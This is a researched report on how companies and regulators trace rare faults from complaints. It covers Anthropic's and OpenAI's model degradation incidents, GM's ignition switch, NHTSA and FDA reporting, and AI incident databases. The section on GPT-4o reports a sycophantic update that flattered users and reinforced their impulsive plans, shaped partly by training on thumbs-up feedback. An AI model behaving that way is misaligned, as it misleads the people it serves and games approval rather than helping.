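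The sorting may have put as many as 37% of reports about a test version of PowerPoint in the wrong bucket, mostly by splitting reports of one bug across several buckets, which makes the bug look rarer than it is. The counts also measure crashes rather than people. During an outbreak of malicious software in 2007, a single computer reported 27,000 errors. But Microsoft had an independent estimate of its reporting rate, which few complaint departments have. After monitoring more than 100,000 computers, it believed that users submitted 40% to 50% of reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on its successor, Vista.

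Microsoft's programmers were about five times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person. Glerum and colleagues point out that an automatic report records the program's internal state, while a person can describe only the symptoms. Crashes may also be more serious than the average complaint, which would explain part of the difference. But Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed programmers and users at three open-source projects, and their results support the point about symptoms. Aranda's *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2011) gives the number of responses as 466. Developers said that steps to reproduce the fault, stack traces and test cases helped them, but users had the most difficulty supplying these.

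### When engineers can't reproduce the fault

A developer who can't make a failure happen again may close the report as "cannot reproduce". For a rare fault, this is the most likely result even when the report is correct. Suppose a fault spoils 0.8% of a chatbot's answers at random. An engineer who tries 20 times has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer would need about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and would then have to recognise the bad answer.

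Windows Error Reporting collected enough reports to help programmers find bugs that had been in Windows and Office for more than five years and were too rare to isolate in a laboratory. In a study of 3.6 million users of another Microsoft program, fewer than 1% had a failure in a month, and fewer than a quarter of those had a second, so the failure would have looked like an isolated accident to most people who had one.

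Bugs are harder to reproduce in language models. A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer and then a bad one. A bad answer also doesn't stop the program or trigger an error, so there is no failed instruction from which to build a label. Engineers have to work from users' descriptions, such as a complaint that the model has become lazy or forgetful. OpenAI could trace the goblins partly because software can count a word, but most poor answers contain nothing as easy to count.

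Two faults at Anthropic suggest that a fault is easier to trace when it causes error messages than when it only makes answers worse. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch sent too much traffic to some of the company's servers, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 saw error messages for about two hours over two days. Anthropic published the cause on the second day, in *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). In August 2025, another routing fault had sent requests to the wrong servers, which returned worse answers instead of error messages. Anthropic took about a month to release a fix. The two faults differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

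Asking a user to reproduce a problem can remove the conditions that caused it. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who complained was told to reproduce the issue in a new chat and send the chat's identifier to support. This gives engineers a record to examine and keeps private details off a public forum. But a fault that appears only in long or resumed conversations may not appear in a new one. A user later wrote in the thread that they could not tell whether the issue had been fixed.

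### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure that users noticed before the company's tests detected it. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for very long texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers misdirected more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

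The harm was uneven, so two programmers could have disagreed about whether Claude had got worse and both been right. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server as the first. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers, while an engineer who repeated a question in a conversation routed to the right server would probably have learned little. On Google's cloud service, the problem affected fewer than one request in 250,000.

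The second bug began on 25 August, when the company put a faulty configuration on some of its servers. Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. Software could at least check for unexpected characters, and Anthropic later added a test for them.

The third bug affected how Claude chose its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and to save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely ones. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of likely tokens, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the error in the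 approximate method, so removing it exposed that error.

This third bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. The earliest reports looked like normal variation in user feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Results from the company's evaluations (standard sets of tasks with scored answers) varied too much from run to run and did not show the decline. Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so a bad token early in an answer didn't necessarily lower the final score. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

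The reason other companies can learn most from is that Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routing change. The company saw the rise but did not immediately connect it to the change, because the change had seemed routine. A dated list of every change, shown beside the number of complaints, might have helped the company see the connection sooner.

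Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In its public incident log, it thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Reports from users of an older model, Claude Opus 3, matched the symptoms of the third bug, and the company reversed the change for that model too. It also sensibly reversed the change for Sonnet 4, where its engineers had good reason to suspect the bug but had never managed to reproduce it.

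Anthropic switched to an exact method for choosing tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build better tools for investigating feedback without giving up users' privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, thought the more basic problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for someone to read. Hearn's criticism fits the compiler bug best. A unit test of the token-selection code could not have shown that requests were going to the wrong servers.

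### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, Claude Code got worse again for different reasons: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding Claude's record of its reasoning, and a system prompt instruction that limited answer length. The first two overlapped, and the third began after Anthropic had fixed both. Anthropic said none of the three affected its API, so the continuous tests it had promised after the earlier bugs might not have found them.

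Anthropic's account shows that its tests failed in a different way each time.

| Change | Dates in effect | Why testing did not prevent it | What led to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, and the company thought the gain in speed was worth it | Users said they preferred better answers |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and other experiments hid it from staff | Users' reports, followed by more than a week of investigation |
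| Limit on length | 16 to 20 April | The evaluations that the company ran showed no decline | A wider set of evaluations, run while removing lines of the prompt one at a time |

The company's tests detected the effect of the first change, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. More tests of the same kind would have given it the same information. The complaints showed what people wanted from the product.

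The second was an ordinary programming error of the kind triage usually handles well. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and the company's own use of the product. Staff were using a version with an experimental feature that customers didn't have. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version, so their failure to reproduce it was weak evidence that it didn't exist.

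Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case" (an unusual combination of conditions), were common for some users. Willison (2026), who had 11 such sessions open when he read the explanation, estimated that he spent more time working in old sessions than in new ones. An average over all users would have made the bug look minor, even though some of the heaviest users met it every day. A company that discounted their complaints as unrepresentative would have lost some of its best evidence of the bug.

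Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. It also tested whether AI code review could have caught the second bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Finding a bug that is known to be there is easier than checking thousands of mostly harmless changes, and the company doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

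Since then, Anthropic has said it will have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers. It has also said it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and will introduce any change that might make Claude less capable gradually, with time to watch for problems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues for such testing more generally, because teams without good evaluations discover problems only after release, when fixing one failure can create others.

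On 23 April, Anthropic published its explanation and reset every subscriber's usage limits. A reset is an individual remedy, like a refund, and on its own it might have ended many of the complaints without anyone learning what had gone wrong. The explanation included dates, causes and version numbers, so customers could check whether a bad week in March matched one of the faults, and other developers could look for the same mistakes in their own products. The extra usage didn't repair poor code that customers had already accepted.

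The explanation came late for some users. Nine days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic would not answer the magazine's specific questions on the record about the complaints. A later Fortune report (2026) said that some customers cancelled and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". InfoQ (2026) describes two criticisms that remained after the explanation. One user said Anthropic should tell people when it changes the system prompt, particularly if its published test scores came from an older one. Others said Claude Code was passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's explanation did not cover the complaint about Haiku.

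An investigation may also end without finding one main cause. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that Codex had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found no large problem that would explain a consistent decline, and attributed the complaints to changes in how Codex behaved and several smaller faults. That may well be right, since complaints don't have to share a cause. But in January 2026 a user, johnzfitch, claimed in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to have traced a slowdown to a security change that OpenAI had released on 1 October, a month before the team published its findings. The user links to a fix in Codex's public code, but this is the user's own account and doesn't establish how many of the original complaints the change explains. The case still shows the value of letting outsiders inspect the code and reopen the question.

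### When users liked the flaw

Anthropic's users correctly reported problems that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when favourable feedback from users helped persuade it to release a harmful update to GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people but also reinforcing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback entered the process twice, first in reinforcement learning. There, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores the model's answers already received. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

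OpenAI then used feedback to decide whether to release the result. It ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The company's evaluations also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released the model.

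A large sample doesn't correct this kind of error. In a hypothetical example, users approve of 70% of the old model's answers. The new model encourages users to do something dangerous in 2% of conversations, and 90% of those users approve of the answer. In the other 98% of conversations, approval is 72%. Overall approval is therefore 72.4%, which is higher than it would be without the dangerous conversations. Testing more people would only measure this misleading score more precisely.

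OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a broader repair by restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try updates early. Giving testers more influence also has drawbacks. Experts can dislike a harmless change of style, and a company that delayed every update that felt wrong to someone would delay many good ones. In this case, OpenAI could have responded to the testers' unease by looking for a specific fault before release,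 for example by reading the new model's replies to people who described a bad plan.

OpenAI's explanation is partly a guess. The company calls its account of the training an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. The evidence that the A/B test missed the problem is firmer, because the company had the results before it released the model.

### Sorting complaints with a language model

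Crash reports are easy to group because software labels them, whereas customers write complaints in their own words. One of the travel company's 40 customers might say that the total was wrong, another that they had never asked for insurance, and a third that the company was a fraud. A search for "insurance" would find only the second. A language model can read all three complaints alongside the booking records and recognise that they describe the same event.

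In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups conversations in this way. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A model then reads examples from each group and gives the group a title. Analysts see each group's title and size without reading the conversations. Anthropic designed Clio to study how people use Claude and to detect misuse, so success at those tasks would not show that it could trace faults.

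Clio hides small groups because a description of very few people could identify one of them, but this can also hide rare faults. If the travel company hid every group with fewer than 50 customers, its analysts would never see the 40 who complained about the fee. The company could lower the limit for complaints, since those customers have chosen to report a problem and may expect someone to read what they wrote.

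A more fundamental difficulty is that grouping reports by meaning puts similar symptoms together, even when their causes differ. A language model might reasonably have put all the complaints about Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 in one group, although they had three causes. It would probably have put complaints about usage limits in another group, although Anthropic attributes them to one of the same three causes. Complaints about usage limits can also have different causes. When Codex users made the same complaint, OpenAI traced some of the reports to a fraud-prevention system that was wrongly restricting certain accounts.

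To trace complaints to a shared cause, a company needs to know what else the affected conversations have in common. Microsoft found the faulty driver by comparing how common it was on computers that crashed with how common it was on computers in general. An AI company can make the same comparison with servers, software versions and settings. Suppose 1,000 people complain in a week that answers have become worse, and 200 of their conversations went through a group of servers that handles 2% of all traffic. Those servers account for 20% of the complaints, ten times their share of the traffic, so engineers should examine them first. They can find this pattern without knowing exactly what each customer means by "worse", but they need a record of which server handled each conversation, including the ones nobody complained about.

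The comparison would have worked for Anthropic's routing bug. It would work less well for a flaw in the model itself, because every conversation runs on the same weights, so there is no unaffected group of servers to compare. The company can instead compare the new model with the previous one, as OpenAI did with its goblins, or look for a kind of request that goes wrong more often than others.

Sorting complaints also can't reveal a problem that people don't complain about. Many of the users GPT-4o flattered were presumably pleased. With suitable privacy controls, a company could have a language model read a sample of all conversations, not only the complaints. But if the model grouped conversations by how satisfied the user seemed, it would count those with flattered users as successes. To find the flaw, the company would have to have the model check for something else, such as whether the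 assistant had agreed with a plan it should have challenged.

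## How do product regulators get from single reports to a recall?

A software company can mostly decide whether to look for a shared cause behind its complaints, but American carmakers have less choice. Drivers can complain to a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can compare reports from owners across the country. If a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must offer every owner a repair, a replacement or a refund, whether or not they have complained. This process, called a recall, combines a look-back (a search for everyone affected) with a remedy for all of them.

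### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation gets its information mainly from complaints that the public sends by letter, telephone or website, and from "early warning" data that manufacturers send every quarter under the TREAD Act of 2000. Most of the manufacturers' data arrives only as counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealer reports, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). The office can't trace a count to a particular car without asking the manufacturer for more information. Manufacturers must send a document about each case for claims of death or injury and for some technical reports on failures. The best of these technical reports include a technician's analysis of the cause.

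NHTSA screeners read the complaints and pass on those that may concern safety. If several seem to describe the same fault, staff can propose an investigation. The investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, which should take 120 days, and may continue with an engineering analysis, which should take no more than a year. Anyone can also petition the agency to look for a defect, and it must answer within 120 days.

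Even when a part often fails, a recall requires someone to find that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer usually makes this finding itself, and then has five working days to notify NHTSA. General Motors (2014), for example, told the agency it had decided that "a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists" in several of its models. The manufacturer identifies the affected cars by model and year, and uses registration records to write to their owners.

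In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and judged that 32,482 needed further review. It opened 88 investigations but oversaw 966 recalls, covering 38.6 million vehicles. The inspector general's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) explains that manufacturers often start a recall after talking to the agency but before it opens a formal investigation. The recalls covered more than 500 vehicles for every complaint. Complaints did not prompt all of those recalls, but the ratio suggests how many people who never reported a problem a recall can help.

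### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took more than ten years to recall cars with a fatal fault. The ignition switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

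GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) describes engineers who knew about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. The engineers who looked into the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

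They therefore treated the switch as a matter of customer convenience, and several committees debated whether a repair was worth the money. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Valukas thought the cost would have been "immaterial" if they had classified the fault correctly. A support agent who files a complaint about the travel company's insurance fee under "billing query" makes the same kind of choice, because the category helps determine who sees it and how urgently they respond.

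GM did offer remedies. In February 2005 it sent dealers a notice, quoted in Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), which warned that the car might stall and told them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to customers. A service bulletin that December offered a key insert that made the key less likely to turn by accident. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), an early draft of the bulletin used the word "stall", but GM took it out because it believed customers might connect stalling with safety.

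Only drivers who complained to a dealer after their cars stalled would learn about the insert. Representative Tim Murphy read this finding from Valukas's report at a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). The insert may have helped those drivers, but everyone else kept driving with the same switch and no warning.

Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told Insurance Journal (2014) that carmakers often use service bulletins and "satisfaction campaigns" to avoid a formal recall. A bulletin is a sensible way to deal with a squeaky door but a poor way to deal with a dangerous fault, because the owner may not notice the fault until it causes a crash.

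### Who knew what at GM

In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the weak switch, approved a stronger one but kept the old part number. Anyone who looked up the part would have concluded it had never changed. Investigators later noticed that airbag failures were far less common in newer Cobalts but couldn't explain why. DeGiorgio told them he had not changed the switch, and has since said he does not remember changing it.

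By 2007 different parts of the company held most of the facts they needed.

| Who at GM | What they had | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers reviewing complaints | Reports that a bumped key could stop the car | The effect on the airbags |
| DeGiorgio | Knowledge that the first switch was below specification and that he had approved a new one | He did not tell the investigators |
| Warranty staff | A 2006 email saying that the switch now took more force to turn | Why the change mattered |
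| Legal staff and crash investigators | Records of airbag failures, and a police report that explained one of them | Nobody investigating the switch reported reading the police report until 2014 |

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, wrote the police report on a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers. He found the ignition of the wrecked Cobalt in the "accessory" position, then found GM's bulletin to dealers and five complaints to NHTSA about Cobalts stalling. From these he concluded that the key had moved before the crash and disabled the airbags. GM had an electronic copy of his report in its files by 2007. At the hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith said that only one person, a legal assistant, had opened it in about six years.

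GM's warranty records contained more evidence of the ignition switch defect. Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee searched about 150,000 of them and found 133 claims about cars that stopped after a bump or a knock to the key (*GM Warranty Claims for Ignition Switch Defects on Recalled Vehicles*, 2014). In the first, from June 2003, a technician reproduced the fault. Another technician named a weak spring in the switch as the cause. At least eight of the claims repeat the model, mileage and date of another, so the number of cars is probably a little lower than 133. But the staff's simple text search would have missed claims worded differently.

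The staff already understood the fault when they searched, so their results don't prove that GM could easily have picked out those 133 claims in 2005. But several GM committees were discussing the key then, so someone at GM knew which words to look for.

In 2013 an outside expert working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt finally explained the difference between the model years by taking two switches apart and seeing that they did not match. GM took another ten months to begin the recall, which covered 2.6 million cars by the end of March 2014.

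GM at first linked 13 deaths to the ignition switch. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The fund also considered crashes in which the airbags weren't the issue, so the two figures measure different things. Even so, counting only the cases GM already recognised would have badly underestimated the harm.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called Valukas's report a corporate defence and accused him of leaving out evidence that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. At the hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that in June 2004 GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles because of stalling. This makes it harder to accept that nobody at GM could have recognised stalling as a safety defect, though it doesn't show that the engineers working on the Cobalt were lying. Valukas replied that his task was to establish the facts and that the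 board had to judge the people involved.

Under a settlement with NHTSA (2014), GM paid $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days. This was the maximum penalty, and less than 1% of the company's net income for the previous year.

### How the regulator missed it

NHTSA had received information about the switch as early as 2003. GM gave it the trooper's report in June 2007, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it noted the possible link between the switch and the airbags. In November 2007, staff proposed an investigation into airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. The agency decided against it and kept no record of why. One screener was supposed to keep watching the issue but left in 2008, and nobody took over. NHTSA had also commissioned three crash investigations, and one of the reports explained the theory about the switch, according to the House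 Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014).

In 2015, the inspector general found wider problems with how complaints were screened. Eight screeners received about 330 complaints a day, or roughly 40 each, and set aside about 90% of them. That could be reasonable, since many complaints have little to do with safety, but half the screeners said they didn't consistently search for similar complaints before deciding. A screener who reads a single report of a stall that ended safely at the roadside may not consider it serious.

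The manufacturers' data could be inconsistent or incomplete. Manufacturers sorted failures into 24 categories, although an average car may have more than 15,000 components. One company could report a broken airbag part inside a seat as an airbag fault, another as a seat fault and a third as an electrical fault. NHTSA's staff said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". The office's director said the office relied on an "honor system", and one manufacturer admitted in 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury.

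The office also didn't work out what results its statistical tests would give if there were no defect, so its staff couldn't tell a real rise in failures from ordinary variation.

GM's unannounced change to the switch made the pattern even harder to see. In a letter to Valukas, Ditlow (2014) argued that the change had misled NHTSA when the agency looked at the problem again in 2010. If cars with the old switch produce eight complaints a year per 10,000 cars and those with the new switch produce none, the overall rate falls to four once half the cars have the new switch. The fault then appears half as common, but the old cars are just as dangerous as before. Ditlow suspected that GM had done this deliberately, whereas Valukas found that DeGiorgio had acted alone.

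NHTSA later reorganised the office and increased the staff of its main divisions from 54 to 88. When the inspector general checked again, 26 of the 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days instead of 120. Staff blamed the large number of letters, slow replies from manufacturers and, in some cases, the time it took to word refusals tactfully. Managers said that being thorough takes time, which is fair, since an unnecessary recall can send millions of people to a garage. But thoroughness doesn't explain why 41% of the office's records, including some about fires and fuel leaks, lacked the score it uses to decide which issues are most urgent.

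### Medical devices and medicines

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Each report covers an individual case, whereas carmakers submit quarterly counts.

Device makers are also legally required to analyse their own complaint records, repair records and other data for recurring faults and, where necessary, take corrective and preventive action (CAPA). This means finding the cause, correcting it, and checking that the change worked without making the device less safe. If a hospital returns a pump with a cracked battery cover, a new pump solves the hospital's problem, but the manufacturer still has to consider whether other covers will crack. A manufacturer that decides not to investigate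 a complaint must record the reason.

CAPA doesn't guarantee that a company will find the right cause. The company may retrain staff because that is cheap and easy to document, even where poor training causes few of the failures, as was true in the hospitals Tucker studied.

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes harm. They can still use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

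| | Liver injury | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,990 | 197,010 | 199,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 3% of reports about the new drug (30 ÷ 1,000) and 1% of reports about the others (1,990 ÷ 199,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. If the new drug's share had matched that of the others, there would have been about 10 reports of liver injury instead of 30.

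This doesn't mean the drug triples the risk. The calculation uses only reports, and most people who have a bad reaction never report it. If people report every kind of reaction equally rarely, the ratio stays the same. But if a newspaper story about the drug prompts another 30 reports of liver injury, the ratio nearly doubles even though the drug is no more harmful. If 1,000 more people report a rash instead, liver injury falls to 1.5% of the new drug's reports and the ratio drops to 1.5. A large number of complaints about a mild problem can therefore hide a serious one. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but what threshold to use and how often to check are separate statistical questions.

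An AI company could use the same method if it had saved its complaints but not the number of conversations each model handled. It could check whether, say, invented citations made up a larger share of complaints about a new model than about the old one.

Collecting reports in one place doesn't help outsiders who can't see them. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known device problems, which it left out of its public database. This saved its staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database held 84 reports on surgical staplers for 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the database would have thought such failures were rare. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

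These systems already cover some AI products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have noticed and reported their mistakes. A hospital will usually notice when a scanner stops working, but it's less likely to notice when software misses a few more tumours than it should, especially if doctors catch some of them.

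### Recalls by software update

Four months after GM began its recall, dealers had repaired almost 200,000 of the 2.6 million cars, or less than 8%. The company had to make the parts, and owners had to open a letter and visit a dealer. A company that can update software remotely may be able to repair every car within days, and the owner may not have to do anything.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis because their software could let them drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had begun installing the corrected software the previous November, so the recall brought no cars in for repair. But it put the fault, the affected software and the collisions on the public record, where competitors and city officials could read about them.

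Tesla had earlier tried to skip this step. In September 2021 it sent its cars an update that helped its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA was already investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and it asked Tesla why there had been no recall. The agency held that an update that corrects a safety defect requires a recall notice, just as a new part would. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since objected that "recall" is the wrong word for a remote update. The word does suggest a trip to the garage, but renaming the notice would meet his objection.

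A recall notice also gives the regulator a specific fix to check. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for drivers who stopped paying attention while using Autopilot. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said its buses had recorded further violations after Waymo changed the software. An update to the driving software also would not necessarily prevent violations that begin with a remote assistant's mistake, as one of Waymo's did.

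Companies shouldn't have to file a notice for every software update, because updates are so frequent that the important notices would get lost among the trivial ones. The FDA's rules for medical devices offer a compromise. A manufacturer must report a correction made to reduce a health risk. If it decides a correction doesn't need reporting, it must record what it changed and why it didn't report it, and an inspector can later read that record.

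Chatbots have no general equivalent of a vehicle recall. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it restored the older model for all users, including those who had liked the new one, but it decided for itself how much to publish about the cause. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harm from AI after release. They think existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it uncovers, and that the reports would also show where those regulators need new powers.

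A silent software update can destroy the kind of evidence that survived GM's silent change to its switches. Millions of the old switches were still in cars in 2013, so an expert could buy one, take it apart and compare it with a newer one. A remote update replaces the old software everywhere it runs, perhaps overnight. After that, someone harmed the week before can't reproduce the failure, and nobody outside the company can compare the two versions. To keep both possible, the company would have to give every version its own number, record when each one was in use, and save a copy that an investigator could run.

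## What can public AI incident databases show about repeated failures?

NHTSA can compare complaints from car owners across the United States, but few AI systems have a regulator that does the same. Outsiders who want to know whether an AI product has failed before often have to rely on incident databases, which catalogue notable failures, mostly from news reports. These databases can show that the same kind of failure has happened at several organisations, which no company could learn from its own complaints. They are much less useful for measuring how often it happens.

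### How the two main databases work

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of them. Aviation's accident records were the model. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Each incident gets one number, and editors file later reports of the same event under it. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828.

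The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of its importance. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between one and 58 reports per incident, and a single prolific submitter had often supplied most of them. One such submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard irrelevant events and sort the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. They then compare each new event with earlier ones and merge any that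 match. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A death, the family's lawsuit and the eventual settlement could therefore appear as three incidents.

On 3 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the latest number in the AI Incident Database. But the previous day's hazards included Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. The OECD's description of the monitor as an "automated media discourse monitor" is fair.

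Some other catalogues cover one subject or use a different kind of source. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions databases of political deepfakes and of lawsuits over AI, as well as the AI Vulnerability Database, which records weaknesses in AI systems. Such a catalogue can include a weakness before it has harmed anyone, so it is closer to a record of flaws than of incidents.

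### One entry for 8,000 people

The editors of an incident database have to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The AI Incident Database recorded these bans as a single incident. It also recorded a single incident when a name-reading system skipped or misannounced graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona, so the two count equally in a tally of entries.

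Paeth and colleagues call this problem "multiplicity". A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, and the database can't hold a separate entry for each. Its editors have proposed recording "variants", incidents that share a system, a cause and a similar harm with one already in the database. This would be a good way to record a systemic flaw, but an editor would need to know the cause, which news reports seldom give. For example, the database has dozens of entries about Tesla crashes, but reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one cause from another.

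The databases are better at showing that a failure isn't confined to one product. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026. In three of them, lawyers' court filings contained false quotations or citations, reportedly from three different AI tools: Claude, ChatGPT and Westlaw's CoCounsel. A judge who sanctions a lawyer deals with one filing, but a reader who compares the entries can see that switching tools may not solve the problem.

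### Why most corrected cases never appear

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions for a harm to reach a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, someone must disclose it, the database must pick it up, and it must fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded half of the remaining harms, only one in 64 would reach the database.

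The travel company's insurance fee would probably never reach an incident database. Most of the customers who paid it never noticed, and the few who complained got refunds, which left them with little reason to call a journalist. A small wrong charge is also unlikely to make the news. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, became news after Jake Moffatt turned down a coupon and took the airline to a tribunal.

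Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard, such as a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media. Their example of a harm that databases are likely to miss is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No one affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

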